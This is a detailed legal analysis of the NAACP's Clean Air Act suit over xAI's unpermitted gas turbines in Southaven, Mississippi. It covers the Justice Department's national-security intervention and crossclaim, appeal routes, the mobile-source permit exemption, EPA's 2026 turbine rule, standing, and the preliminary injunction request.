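The NAACP's lawyers mostly attacked the department's motives. "This isn't about national security," said Laura Thoms of Earthjustice. Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center said the department had raised "vague" security concerns instead of disputing that xAI was polluting without permits. Abre' Conner, the NAACP's director of environmental and climate justice, told Mississippi Today that polluting industries should not benefit "at the expense of the health of Black communities".

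Adam Gustafson, who leads the Justice Department's environment division, said the government would not "sit idly by" while private groups used environmental laws to undermine national security.

The "vague" criticism is about half right, because Stanley was fairly specific about the number of targets and the amount of text that Maven handles but vague about what the turbines have to do with either. The suspicion about motives does not show that the security claim is false, since an administration can favor a political ally and also have a real military interest in the ally's product. The lawyers' point about permits is stronger, because Grok's usefulness to the military is no evidence that the turbines comply with the Clean Air Act.

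Before the lawsuit, others had doubted that the military should use Grok at all. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), cited reports that the chatbot had promoted Holocaust denial and produced fake pornographic images of real people. Those failures concern the public chatbot and may not carry over to the Grok Gov Model, but that model derives from the same commercial models, so the worry is fair.

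### The Act's own national security exemptions

Congress did provide for cases in which air pollution rules conflict with national security. Two provisions of the Act let the president grant exemptions:

| | 42 U.S.C. § 7412(i)(4) | 42 U.S.C. § 7418(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose pollution? | Any stationary source | Sources belonging to executive branch agencies |
| Which rules? | Standards for hazardous pollutants | Most air pollution requirements |
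| What must the president find? | The technology to comply is not available, and an exemption is in the national security interest | An exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States" |
| How long? | Up to two years, renewable | Up to one year, renewable |

In both cases, the president must report the exemptions to Congress. Section 7418(b) also allows the president to exempt equipment that the armed forces own or operate, if it is "uniquely military in nature".

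The department did not invoke either provision in its June motion, and neither would have ended the lawsuit. MZX Tech, a private company, owns the turbines, so § 7418(b) does not cover them. Section 7412(i)(4) can cover a private plant, and Trump used it in 2025 to give dozens of coal-fired power plants more time to meet a rule on toxic emissions. But it could defeat only the NAACP's formaldehyde claim, not the two claims about missing construction permits. Trump would also have to find that the necessary technology was unavailable, although xAI has told Mississippi that its smaller turbines already use catalysts that reduce formaldehyde.

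A separate provision, § 7410(f), covers energy emergencies. If the president finds an emergency severe enough, a governor may suspend, for up to four months, parts of the state's plan that apply to a fuel-burning plant. The governor must first find high unemployment or a loss of energy for homes near the plant, and neither condition obviously exists in Southaven. The department did not rely on this provision either.

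These limits are a problem for the department's theory. When Congress let security override the Act, it required a decision by the president and set a time limit. Under the department's reading, its own lawyers could protect a private plant from a citizen suit with no presidential finding and no end date. The department could reply that declining to enforce the law does not exempt xAI from it, but people living near the plant would hardly notice the difference.

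### The claim in October

On October 12, xAI filed a brief supporting the government's request that the Fifth Circuit pause the case. xAI made a stronger version of the security claim, saying that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", whereas in June Stanley had described strikes that were already over. xAI did not name the conflict and cited declarations already filed in Judge Brown's court. It also predicted billions of dollars in losses for itself and disruption for hundreds of millions of users.

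A week later, Judge Brown set the security rationale aside as irrelevant to the motion to dismiss. The judge did not find that Stanley was wrong or that the military could do without Grok. Those questions matter more to the NAACP's request to shut down the turbines before trial.

The department repeated and strengthened the claim anyway in the complaint it filed on October 23. In June, it had said the turbines power AI innovation that "supports" military operations. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, it called that innovation "essential" to those operations, citing the same June declaration.

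## The government's appeal and its claim against the NAACP

By the time it filed the October 23 complaint, the government had spent almost two months trying to get a ruling it could appeal.

### The August conference and the September appeal

Judge Brown held a status conference by telephone in August 2026, while the government's motion was pending. According to Moltzen, she said that she intended to deny the dismissal. In its October brief to the Fifth Circuit, xAI instead said she had stated an intent to deny intervention, which would have kept the government out of the case. The difference matters because a refusal to let someone join a case is much easier to appeal than a refusal to dismiss one. Her October 19 order, which let the government in, fits Moltzen's account better, though she may have changed her mind after the conference.

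After the conference, the judge issued no written order but continued to plan an October hearing on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. On September 1, the Justice Department asked her to rule by September 10 or pause the case while the department went to the appeals court. It objected that the parties were preparing for the hearing while the United States "has not been allowed to participate" (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*).

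The department's argument had some merit, since the Act lets the government intervene "at any time" and a party that joins just before a hearing has little time to prepare evidence or witnesses. But the department had caused part of the delay by tying its request to join the case to a demand that the case end at once, and by filing the first version of its motion without the backing of EPA's administrator. Judge Brown could probably have granted a simple request to intervene much faster.

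The judge had not ruled by September 10. The government filed a notice of appeal on September 18, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). It argued that the judge's failure to rule on the original motion, then 95 days old, amounted to a "constructive denial". xAI supported the appeal in an October 12 brief, writing that "intervention delayed became intervention denied", Bot Mutiny reported.

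### Final orders and constructive denials

A federal appeals court can normally hear an appeal only from a "final decision" (28 U.S.C. § 1291), which leaves the trial judge nothing to do but carry out the judgment. A judge may make dozens of rulings before then. If parties could appeal each one immediately, a wealthy litigant could stall a case for years, often over rulings that turned out not to affect the result.

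Some rulings can be appealed immediately. Someone who claims a right to intervene may appeal a refusal, because the refusal ends the case for that person. A party may also appeal an order granting or refusing an injunction, since serious harm could occur before the case ends.

A judge could block an appeal under these exceptions by never ruling, so appeals courts sometimes treat a long enough delay as a refusal. In *United States v. Lynd* (1962), the Justice Department asked a federal judge in Mississippi for an injunction against a county registrar who was keeping Black residents from registering to vote. The judge put off a decision, and the Fifth Circuit treated the delay as a refusal and allowed an appeal.

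Whether a judge's delay amounts to refusing an injunction depends on what the party could lose by waiting. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), Venezuelan detainees in Texas feared that the government would remove them from the country within hours. The Supreme Court held that a trial judge had effectively refused them an injunction by not acting for a little over 14 hours. The government faced less urgency in the Southaven case. It risked missing a hearing, or arriving at one badly prepared, but the judge could still let it intervene beforehand.

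SpaceX, now xAI's parent, had tried a similar appeal in a dispute with the National Labor Relations Board. Law360's *5th Circ. Pauses NLRB Suit Against SpaceX Amid New Appeal* reported that a Fifth Circuit panel paused the board's case while it considered whether a trial judge had effectively denied the company's request for an injunction. In March 2025, the Fifth Circuit found that the judge had not and dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction, according to U.S. Chamber's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v NLRB*.

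### Why Judge Brown called the appeal premature

In her October 19 order, Judge Brown held that the government's appeal came too early because her remarks at the August conference were not a ruling. Judges often give a tentative view at such conferences to help the parties plan, and they can change it until they issue an order. The Justice Department had seemed to understand this on September 1, when it complained that she had not "ruled on the amended motion".

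Her holding also preserved her authority to decide the motion. A valid appeal normally prevents the trial judge from ruling on the disputed question until the appeals court has finished with it. If the September appeal had been valid, the government could have argued that she had no authority to rule on its motion in October.

An early notice of appeal can sometimes take effect later, once the judge formally enters a decision she has already announced. That rule does not help the government much here. The government had appealed as an outsider excluded from the case, but the judge then let it in. Her refusal to dismiss remained, but the exception that lets excluded outsiders appeal does not cover that refusal.

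The Supreme Court dealt with a similar situation in *Stringfellow v. Concerned Neighbors in Action* (1987), a case about a hazardous waste site in California. A trial judge let a group of neighbors join the government's lawsuit but limited what they could do in it. The neighbors wanted to appeal the limits immediately, but the Court held that they had to wait until the case ended. The federal government is now in much the same position in Southaven, where it is a party to the lawsuit but has less power than it wanted.

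### The Fifth Circuit's refusal to pause the case

Along with its appeal, the government asked the Fifth Circuit for a stay, which would have paused the proceedings before Judge Brown. On October 12, xAI filed a brief supporting the request. The appeals court denied the stay sometime between then and October 19. According to Earthjustice, it did so because Judge Brown had not issued a ruling.

The NAACP's Abre' Conner said the Fifth Circuit had recognized "the importance of following Civil Procedure 101", which is a fair description of a narrow procedural defeat. Courts considering a stay usually weigh the appeal's likelihood of success, the harm a delay or pause would cause, and the public interest. If there is no ruling to appeal, they do not need to consider the underlying legal argument. The refusal to grant a stay is therefore almost no indication of whether the Fifth Circuit would accept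 the government's claim to control citizen suits, and it doesn't prevent the government from requesting another stay in a later appeal.

The refusal also did not end the September appeal, which only the Fifth Circuit could dismiss unless the government withdrew it. As of October 12, the Fifth Circuit had not scheduled oral argument. The appeal may have helped the government get a written order a month later, though the October hearing gave Judge Brown a separate reason to decide.

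### The pleading due on October 23

The government still had to file a pleading setting out its "claim or defense," which Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 24(c) requires so that the other parties can see what an intervenor wants. Judge Brown gave the government until October 23, four days after her order, to file it if it wanted to participate in the case.

The department had joined a lawsuit against xAI without having any complaint about xAI. This was awkward because a plaintiff's pleading normally accuses the defendant of something. The NAACP had suggested that the government participate as a defendant or as an amicus, which gives the court its views without becoming a party. xAI objected that the Act did not support this. As a defendant, the government could have argued that the turbines needed no permits, but that role would have undermined its theory, because only a plaintiff can voluntarily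 drop a case.

The department stayed on the plaintiffs' side and filed a claim, known as a crossclaim, against the other plaintiffs, the NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference. The crossclaim is part of the existing lawsuit, although the headline of Moltzen's report, "Trump administration sues NAACP", could suggest a separate one. The only money the government seeks is its legal costs.

The government did not directly answer the NAACP's allegations about permits. It said MDEQ had found no permits necessary and had declined to enforce the rules against xAI. According to Bot Mutiny, the government added in a footnote that it did not intervene as a defendant and so does not have to state defenses to the claims against xAI. Its formal case therefore concerns only who may enforce the Act, whether or not xAI violated it.

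### What the government asks the court to declare

A declaratory judgment states the parties' legal rights without ordering anyone to pay or do anything. An insurance company might seek one to find out whether a policy covers an accident before it refuses to pay. Federal courts may issue one when the parties have a real dispute, but have some discretion to decline. If the losing party ignores the declaration, the winner can return to court for an order enforcing it.

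The government wants Judge Brown to declare that its right to intervene "includes the United States' right to dismiss NAACP's citizen suit" and that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". The first request repeats the interpretation of the Act that she had rejected four days earlier.

Seeking a declaration that the suit cannot proceed could let the government make broader arguments. In June, the department used Article II mainly as a reason to interpret the Act in its favor. In October, it also argued that allowing the NAACP to continue would "impermissibly encroach on the Executive Branch's authority". A court could accept that argument and declare that the suit must stop, even if it agreed with Judge Brown that the Act itself contains no right to dismiss.

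The crossclaim also gives the judge a larger role than the June motion did, because the department is now asking her to decide the extent of its power.

The crossclaim also makes timing less important. The Rule 41 right that the department claimed in June would expire once xAI answered the NAACP's complaint. When Judge Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30, the rules gave the company 14 days to answer, unless she set another deadline. The department could argue that its June motion preserved its right, but a declaration that the suit cannot proceed over its objection would not depend on that argument.

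The department is unlikely to get either declaration from Judge Brown, who also rejected xAI's Article II challenge a week after the department filed the crossclaim. The crossclaim is probably more useful to the department as a way to reach the appeals court.

### Routes to an appeal

The October 19 order did not end the NAACP's case, so it was not a final decision. A crossclaim can make an appeal easier because the judge must eventually enter judgment on it. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 54(b), a judge may enter final judgment on one of several claims, including a crossclaim, before deciding the others if there is "no just reason for delay".

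If Judge Brown dismissed the crossclaim and made that finding, the government could appeal immediately. The Fifth Circuit could then decide whether the executive can stop a citizen suit, and it would not have to decide how much the turbines pollute or whether they need permits. That appeal would be simpler than the September one, in which the government first had to persuade the court that there was a ruling to review.

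But a Rule 54(b) judgment requires Judge Brown's cooperation. She could decide that the crossclaim overlaps too much with the rest of the case, since xAI may raise the same constitutional question when it appeals a final judgment. The government would then have to wait or find another route. The main alternatives are these:

| Route | What it requires | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
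| Collateral order | A conclusive ruling on an important question, separate from the merits, that a later appeal could not effectively review | Courts interpret this exception narrowly |
| Certified appeal, 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b) | An unsettled legal question whose early resolution could shorten the case | Judge Brown and the Fifth Circuit must both agree |
| Appeal over an injunction, 28 U.S.C. § 1292(a)(1) | An order granting or refusing an injunction | The government must wait for a ruling on the turbines |
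| Mandamus, an order directing the trial judge to act | A clear right to relief and no other adequate way to get it | Appeals courts rarely grant it |

The collateral order route is more promising than it may look. The government says it has a right to prevent the litigation, and an appeal after trial would come too late to protect that right. In *Will v. Hallock* (2006), the Supreme Court said that an immediate appeal is justified only if avoiding a trial serves an especially important public interest. It gave the separation of powers as an example, which fits the government's Article II argument fairly well.

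Appeals courts faced a similar problem in 2020 and disagreed about whether the government could immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to let it dismiss a private fraud suit under the False Claims Act. The Ninth Circuit held in *Thrower* that it could not. The Seventh Circuit allowed an appeal in *CIMZNHCA v. UCB* by treating the government's motion to dismiss as a motion to intervene as well. Neither decision binds the Fifth Circuit. The Seventh Circuit's reasoning is also less useful to the government now that Judge Brown has granted its request to intervene.

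An injunction against xAI might bring the constitutional question to the Fifth Circuit sooner than the crossclaim. If Judge Brown ordered xAI to stop the turbines, xAI could appeal immediately and argue that the suit was invalid from the start. The government, now a party, could support that argument and again ask for a stay. The appeal would also involve the evidence about pollution and national security, which the crossclaim mostly avoids.

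### The record up to December 5

The NAACP had 21 days to respond to the crossclaim, or until November 13 if the government served it on the day of filing and nobody obtained an extension. By December 5, 2026, no news outlet had reported a response, a ruling on the crossclaim, a new appeal or another request for a stay. Reporters often ignore routine filings, so the NAACP may have responded anyway. Its public statements on October 20 concerned the earlier orders.

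The government has not filed a new appeal, but it may still do so. Parties have 60 days to appeal in a civil case that includes the United States, so the government has until December 18 to challenge the October 19 order, if that order is appealable. It could also wait for a ruling on the crossclaim before appealing.

The NAACP could ask Judge Brown to dismiss the crossclaim because she has already answered the questions it raises. It would have a good chance of winning, but a quick victory could give the government the final judgment it needs to go back to the Fifth Circuit. The NAACP may therefore prefer that she leave the crossclaim undecided until she has ruled on the turbines.

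## xAI's own motion to dismiss and the permit exemption

The government's crossclaim could end the case without a ruling on whether xAI's turbines needed permits. xAI raised that question in its own June 15 motion to dismiss, arguing that the turbines were exempt, that it had relied on MDEQ's view of them, and that the NAACP had no right to sue. Judge Brown rejected these arguments, along with xAI's constitutional ones, on October 30.

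### MDEQ's two-paragraph letter

The exemption began with a letter on July 25, 2025, in which xAI told MDEQ that it planned to "build energy resources" in DeSoto County, starting with temporary turbines. MDEQ replied on July 29 with a two-paragraph letter, which the NAACP quotes in its brief. The agency called the turbines "mobile" because each would "remain affixed to a portable unit" (a flatbed trailer), and "temporary" because xAI intended to keep each one on the site for less than twelve months.

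News coverage sometimes mentions only the time limit. E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, for example, says regulators told xAI it needed no permits for turbines operating for less than a year. But the NAACP points out that neither letter cited a rule that exempts temporary sources. Governor Reeves relied on the other reason in his May 2026 letter, writing that MDEQ had found the turbines to be "mobile sources", according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

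MDEQ also accepted the company's stated intention instead of an enforceable deadline. The NAACP compared this arrangement to a "pinky swear". The agency did not set retirement dates until a year later, in its July 2026 order.

### The wording of Mississippi's rule

Mississippi's air plan requires a permit for "any new stationary source" before construction begins. It defines a stationary source as "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits or may emit a regulated pollutant. One of its exemptions, Rule 2.13 D(3), covers mobile sources, but the state never defined "mobile".

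xAI's reading has some support in ordinary English, since a truck can tow away a generator on a trailer, making it more mobile than one in a building. But a 200,000-pound machine with an exhaust stack, standing on a concrete pad, also looks like a structure or an installation. The state's wording alone does not determine which description should prevail.

The wording is clearer about temporary sources. The NAACP cites another part of the same rules, which lets the Permit Board give facilities "located only temporarily at a site" a statewide permit or one permit for several areas. A contractor who moves an asphalt plant from one road project to the next could use such a permit. Mississippi therefore considered temporary facilities and offered them a more convenient permit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they need none.

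### The federal category of nonroad engines

Federal rules define a mobile source as "a motor vehicle, nonroad engine or nonroad vehicle". The Southaven turbines are not vehicles, so xAI's argument requires them to be nonroad engines. This category includes the engines in bulldozers and lawnmowers, and many portable generators. EPA regulates such engines mostly through standards that manufacturers must meet, because it would be impractical to require a new construction permit every time a small generator moved to another building site.

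The definition in 40 C.F.R. § 1068.30 sets several conditions for a portable engine, of which these matter most in Southaven:

| A portable engine is a nonroad engine only if | The Southaven turbines |
|---|---|
| Its design allows people to move it from place to place | They are on trailers, but also on concrete pads |
| It stays at one location for no more than 12 months | MDEQ is letting 13 of them stay longer |
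| EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources do not apply to it | EPA has such standards for large gas turbines |

MDEQ's two reasons closely match the first two conditions, so the agency probably had this definition in mind. The passage the NAACP quotes from MDEQ's letter does not mention the third condition.

The NAACP's argument depends mainly on that third condition. The performance standards are national emission limits for new stationary equipment, and those for turbines apply to machines that can burn at least 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour. The first 27 turbines have an average capacity of about 18.3 megawatts. Even if one of them could turn all of its fuel into electricity, which no turbine can, it would need:

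18.3 megawatts × 3.412 million Btu per megawatt-hour ≈ 62.4 million Btu an hour

That is more than six times the threshold, and a real turbine would use much more fuel.

The 12-month condition is a separate problem for xAI. Under the federal definition, an engine that stays on a site for more than 12 months is not a nonroad engine. If one engine replaces another to do the same job, their time there is added together. The 13 turbines with extended deadlines would therefore not qualify as nonroad engines even if the performance standards did not exist.

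One weakness in the NAACP's argument is that the definition of "mobile source" it quotes comes from EPA's rules on how states report their emissions. xAI could object that those rules do not govern permits, but this probably would not help the company much, because the Act itself excludes nonroad engines from its general definition of a stationary source (42 U.S.C. § 7602(z)). A court would still have to decide whether the turbines are nonroad engines.

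A better objection is that the NAACP's reasoning looks circular. It says the turbines cannot be nonroad engines because the performance standards apply to them, but those standards apply only to *stationary* turbines. The answer depends on what EPA means by "stationary", which the agency explained again in January 2026.

### EPA's January 2026 turbine rule

EPA finalized new performance standards for turbines on January 9, 2026, and published them six days later. In the preamble, which explains the rule and precedes the legal text, EPA (2026) wrote that a turbine is stationary if it is neither self-propelled nor "intended to be propelled while performing its function". A turbine mounted on a vehicle or trailer "for portability" can therefore "still be considered stationary". This covers a turbine that generates electricity on a parked trailer, but not an engine in a moving bulldozer.

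The explanation did not change policy, because EPA's 2006 turbine standards already defined "stationary" in nearly the same words. The definition was therefore in force when xAI's first turbines reached Southaven in August 2025.

The rule did introduce a category for temporary turbines. EPA had asked the public whether to exempt them from the standards altogether, since getting a permit could take longer than the need for the power. Some commenters warned that a full exemption could have unintended consequences, and EPA chose a lighter set of requirements instead:

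- The turbine may stay at a single location for up to 24 months.
- It may burn no more than 850 million Btu of fuel an hour at its rated capacity.
- When it burns natural gas, its exhaust may contain no more than 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides.
- The operator can show compliance mainly by keeping the manufacturer's certification.

EPA did not base the limit on selective catalytic reduction, which the NAACP says xAI's larger turbines lack. Industry commenters had argued that requiring this equipment would defeat the purpose of bringing in turbines quickly. xAI can cite EPA's decision as evidence that the agency sees a legitimate use for fast, temporary power. However, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), an EPA fact sheet on the rule, calls turbines in the new category "stationary temporary" turbines, so in EPA's usage a turbine can be temporary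 and still be a stationary source.

#### What the rule implies about permits

The NAACP says the rule confirms that the Southaven turbines are stationary. It quotes a later passage in which EPA says it has historically regulated turbines, "even those that may be portable", as stationary sources, not as nonroad engines. The Justice Department says EPA has rejected the NAACP's theory about permits. According to Greenberg Traurig, the NAACP replied that EPA's own words in the rule are hard to reconcile with that claim.

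A photo caption on Earthjustice's page about the case goes further, saying that EPA "ruled such turbines require permits before they can run". The rule sets emission limits and does not require anyone to get a construction permit. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers expected the parties to disagree about whether the rule affects preconstruction permits at all. The connection is indirect. If the performance standards apply to a turbine, it cannot be a nonroad engine, so it is a stationary source that needs a permit unless some other exemption applies.

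A less noticed passage helps the NAACP more directly. EPA explained that it chose 24 months partly to match a 1978 policy in the PSD permit program, which lets regulators leave emissions lasting no longer than 24 months out of the computer modeling for a permit. That exclusion would be unnecessary if temporary sources did not need a permit.

The part of the rule most useful to xAI newly exempts turbines from the performance standards if they are subject to standards under Title II, the part of the Act for vehicles and nonroad engines. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* calls this "an exemption for nonroad engines". If xAI's turbines qualified, the performance standards would no longer keep them out of the nonroad category. But xAI would have to identify a Title II standard that applies to them, and EPA wrote that it knew of no turbines in temporary use that were subject to one.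 EPA also published the exemption after the first 27 turbines had all arrived, so it would be a poor defense for the months before January 2026.

### Size and permanence

The NAACP has emphasized the turbines' size. According to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026), the NAACP claims that each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, and that "there is nothing 'mobile' about" the plant. In the brief itself, the NAACP says the smaller model is almost 100 feet long and 14 feet high, and a larger model weighs more than 400,000 pounds.

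These figures make xAI's position seem implausible, but they probably matter less than the performance standards. The federal definition of a nonroad engine has no weight limit, and some mining trucks weigh more than the larger turbines but are still mobile.

The work around the turbines is better evidence. According to an engineer's analysis for the NAACP, xAI and MZX Tech ran electric, gas and water lines to each unit, laid concrete slabs, and installed 17 transformers. They also put up three structures, which probably house switching equipment. The NAACP says dismantling all this would take significant time.

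The NAACP also uses this evidence to answer a defense it expected xAI to raise. A company needs a PSD permit before it begins "actual construction", which the federal rules define as physical work "of a permanent nature" on an emissions unit, including laying foundations and underground pipes. xAI could argue that parking a trailer is not permanent construction, or that the slabs and transformers are for the permanent plant at the same address. The NAACP replies that a company should not be able to avoid permits indefinitely by repeatedly swapping one set of turbines for another.

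### Whether a state can waive the requirement

In the NAACP's view, MDEQ could not have exempted xAI from needing a permit. A state plan must be at least as strict as the federal minimum, and Mississippi can change its plan only with EPA's approval, so the agency cannot use a letter to create an exemption that the plan does not contain.

The NAACP cites a 2002 decision from Indiana holding that a state's view of whether the Act applies does not prevent federal enforcement, and argues that the same must be true for citizen suits. It supports this with a Clean Water Act case from the same year, *Association to Protect Hammersley, Eld, and Totten Inlets v. Taylor Resources*, about a mussel farm in Washington State. The state had told the farm that it did not need a federal water permit, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals still let neighbors sue.

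The neighbors then lost because the court agreed that the farm did not need the permit. The case therefore supports the NAACP's position that a court may decide whether a permit was required, but it does not help the NAACP show that xAI's turbines needed one. If MDEQ was right that they did not, xAI should win for the same reason the mussel farm did.

### Standing under the Constitution and under the Act

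xAI also argued that the NAACP was not entitled to bring the case. Lawyers use the word "standing" for two different requirements:

- **Constitutional standing** requires an injury that the defendant's conduct caused and a court can remedy.
- **Statutory standing** requires Congress to have authorized this kind of plaintiff to bring this kind of suit.

A person whose asthma gets worse near a power plant may have constitutional standing but lack statutory standing, for instance if Congress lets only state governments sue. Congress can expand or restrict statutory standing, but it cannot authorize a federal suit by someone who has no injury.

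The Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue "on his own behalf", which gives xAI some basis for objecting that the NAACP is really suing for its members. But the Act defines "person" to include associations, and organizations have brought citizen suits for decades. In *Texans United v. Crown Central Petroleum* (2000), the Fifth Circuit held that an environmental group had standing to sue under the Act because a Texas refinery was harming its members.

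The Act mainly authorizes suits over an "emission standard or limitation", which it defines to include requirements to obtain a permit. That definition matters in a case about missing permits, because a plant without a permit has no permit limits to exceed. A separate clause covers building a major source without a permit.

Judge Brown held that the NAACP and its state conference have statutory standing, according to the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes from her opinion. This is consistent with the Act's wording and the way courts have applied it. It is slightly harder to reconcile with her constitutional ruling, in which she reasoned that citizen plaintiffs "sue on their own behalf", because that describes a neighbor better than an association suing over its members' exposure. If an appeals court thought the difference mattered, the NAACP could ask to add some of its members as plaintiffs.

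Constitutional standing is fairly easy to establish at this stage because the NAACP only has to allege the necessary facts. The NAACP cites a 2026 Fifth Circuit decision that found an injury where people alleged that polluted air would harm their health and spoil their enjoyment of places they visit. The NAACP's members make similar allegations.

At trial, the NAACP will need evidence of standing. In a 2020 ruling in the ExxonMobil case, the Fifth Circuit required citizen plaintiffs to prove standing for each violation for which they sought penalties. Greenberg Traurig noted that the circuit's recent decisions have examined standing and remedies closely. Even if xAI cannot get the whole case dismissed, it could use this approach to challenge individual violations or days, such as days when few turbines were running. The Exxon plaintiffs still won a record penalty under the same test.

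### Deference to MDEQ

xAI told the judge that it had relied on MDEQ's view of the turbines. A company in this position has two related arguments: that the court should accept the regulator's reading of its own rule, and that it would be unfair to punish anyone for following it.

The first argument has some support in the Fifth Circuit. In *Florida Power & Light v. Costle* (1981), the court said EPA should defer to a state's reading of its own air plan if that reading is consistent with the Act. That condition is a problem for xAI because the NAACP says MDEQ's reading conflicts with federal law. Mississippi's Supreme Court also stopped deferring to state agencies' readings of statutes in 2018, and the US Supreme Court ended a similar practice for federal agencies in 2024. Neither decision was about state air plans, but they make it harder to argue that a two-paragraph letter should bind a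 federal court.

Judge Brown found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but that this position did not bind the court, according to Stan. She then applied the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts and concluded that the plant was not a mobile source. As the NAACP had asked, she used a federal definition for the word the state had left undefined.

xAI asked its regulator a question and received a clear answer, so the result may seem harsh. But the company chose to rely on a quick letter instead of getting a permit. Neighbors could comment on xAI's application for the permanent plant and appeal the decision, but they had no similar process for the temporary turbines. A lawsuit was one of the few ways they could challenge MDEQ's conclusion. Greenberg Traurig advised companies in August to treat a state's approval as "important but not conclusive", particularly where EPA's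 statements conflict with it.

### What the October 30 ruling decided

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claim. Judge Brown did not hear witnesses about the turbines' emissions or find that the NAACP's estimates were right. She also did not order xAI to stop the turbines or pay a penalty.

The ruling on mobile sources is mostly an interpretation of law, and the facts behind it are hard to dispute. xAI cannot plausibly deny that it uses large gas turbines, and it has said itself that they are on trailers. The judge may revise her ruling at any time before final judgment, but new evidence is unlikely to change her reading of the federal definition. xAI's best chance of reversing the ruling is probably an appeal.

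The judge rejected the mobile-source exemption, but the NAACP still has to prove that the plant could emit enough pollution to count as a major source. Earthjustice therefore slightly overstated the decision when it said in its summary that "no exceptions" would let "this major source of air pollution" evade the law.

The ruling leaves xAI most vulnerable on the first of the NAACP's three claims, which concerns the state permit that Mississippi requires for new stationary sources of any size. Without the mobile-source exemption, xAI would need to find another exemption or show that the NAACP sued the wrong defendant. The second option looks difficult, at least for MZX Tech, which owns the site and told MDEQ that it was responsible for the turbines. xAI itself could argue that it is only the parent company, although its executives dealt with MDEQ about permits.

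On the PSD claim, xAI can still dispute the emission estimates and whether it began "actual construction". On the hazardous-pollutant claim, it can dispute the formaldehyde estimate, which has the smallest margin.

xAI can also use MDEQ's letter again if the court reaches penalties. Besides supporting a claim of good faith, the letter could help the company argue that it had no fair warning of what the law required, and due process limits penalties in that situation. The NAACP could reply that EPA's definition of a stationary turbine had been public since 2006. That reply is stronger against a company with its own environmental consultants than it would be against a small business with one generator, but MDEQ's letter would still give xAI a respectable case for paying less than the maximum.

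## The request to shut the turbines down before trial

The October 30 ruling let the NAACP's case proceed but left the turbines running. To stop them before trial, the NAACP needs a preliminary injunction, which it requested on May 6, 2026, three weeks after it sued. It asked Judge Brown to bar xAI and MZX Tech from operating "any of the unpermitted turbines" until they have permits and the required pollution controls. As of December 5, no news outlet had reported a decision.

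### The delayed hearing

The plaintiffs presented the motion as urgent in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Ben Grillot, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told the Mississippi Free Press the next day that the center expected a ruling within six weeks, by about mid-June.

The Justice Department's June 15 motion raised the question of whether the case could continue. The court scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24 but postponed it, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). Judge Brown then planned to hold it in October. On October 12, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the hearing was "looming", and the appeals court soon refused to pause the case. Bot Mutiny found no schedule for the next stage in the TechCrunch and CNBC reports on the October 30 ruling. By December 5, no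 outlet had reported that the hearing had taken place or been rescheduled.

The delay helps xAI, which can keep using the turbines as their retirement dates approach. The NAACP could in theory use the government's September argument and tell the Fifth Circuit that such a long wait amounts to refusing the injunction. But Judge Brown has ruled for the NAACP twice, and eight Fifth Circuit judges have expressed doubts about citizen suits, so the NAACP has good reason to wait for her ruling.

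### The four-part test

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that:

1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of harms between the two sides favors the order.
4. The order is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court stated the test this way in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off Southern California because the noise can injure whales. The Court ruled for the Navy and said that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough for a preliminary injunction, which it called "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right". Judge Brown could therefore agree with the NAACP about the law and still refuse to stop the turbines.

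### Likely success

The October 30 ruling bears mainly on the first part of the test. Judge Brown decided that the NAACP may sue, that the citizen suit provision is constitutional, and that the turbines are not mobile sources. If she had ruled for xAI on any of these points, the NAACP would have had little chance of an injunction.

On October 30 the judge assumed the facts in the NAACP's complaint were true, so the NAACP still has to supply evidence. It needs relatively little evidence for the claim about Mississippi's own construction permit. The NAACP submitted the deed to the site, along with manufacturers' specifications, which show that the turbines emit regulated pollutants. It also argues that the companies must prove any exemption they rely on, and that good faith is no defense because the Act imposes strict liability.

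The motion also relies on the claim about a PSD permit for a major source. The evidence for it comes mostly from an engineer named Laufenberg, who analyzed the plant's emissions and construction. The NAACP left its third claim, about hazardous pollutants, out of the motion, although Earthjustice estimated that the 33 turbines then on site could emit 25 tons of formaldehyde a year. Omitting it was probably sensible, because one strong claim is enough for an injunction.

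However, the choice of claim could affect what the judge orders. The state permit claim supports an order to stop running the turbines until the companies have a permit. The PSD claim gives the judge a firmer basis for requiring the best available pollution controls.

### Irreparable harm

A harm is irreparable if a later award of money would not make up for it. The Clean Air Act does not let neighbors recover damages, and a penalty paid to the Treasury would not undo an illness. It is harder to say whether the turbines are likely to make anyone ill, or otherwise harm the NAACP's members, before the case ends.

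Six members submitted sworn declarations. Stephanie Norvell lives less than a mile from the plant. She and her husband are cancer survivors with heart conditions, and she worries about breathing the exhaust while she gardens or has company on the deck. Tracy Thornton used to relax in a renovated garage with the door open but now keeps the door closed. Robert Tipton, who leads the NAACP's DeSoto County chapter and lives about five miles away, fears that the pollution will aggravate his sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

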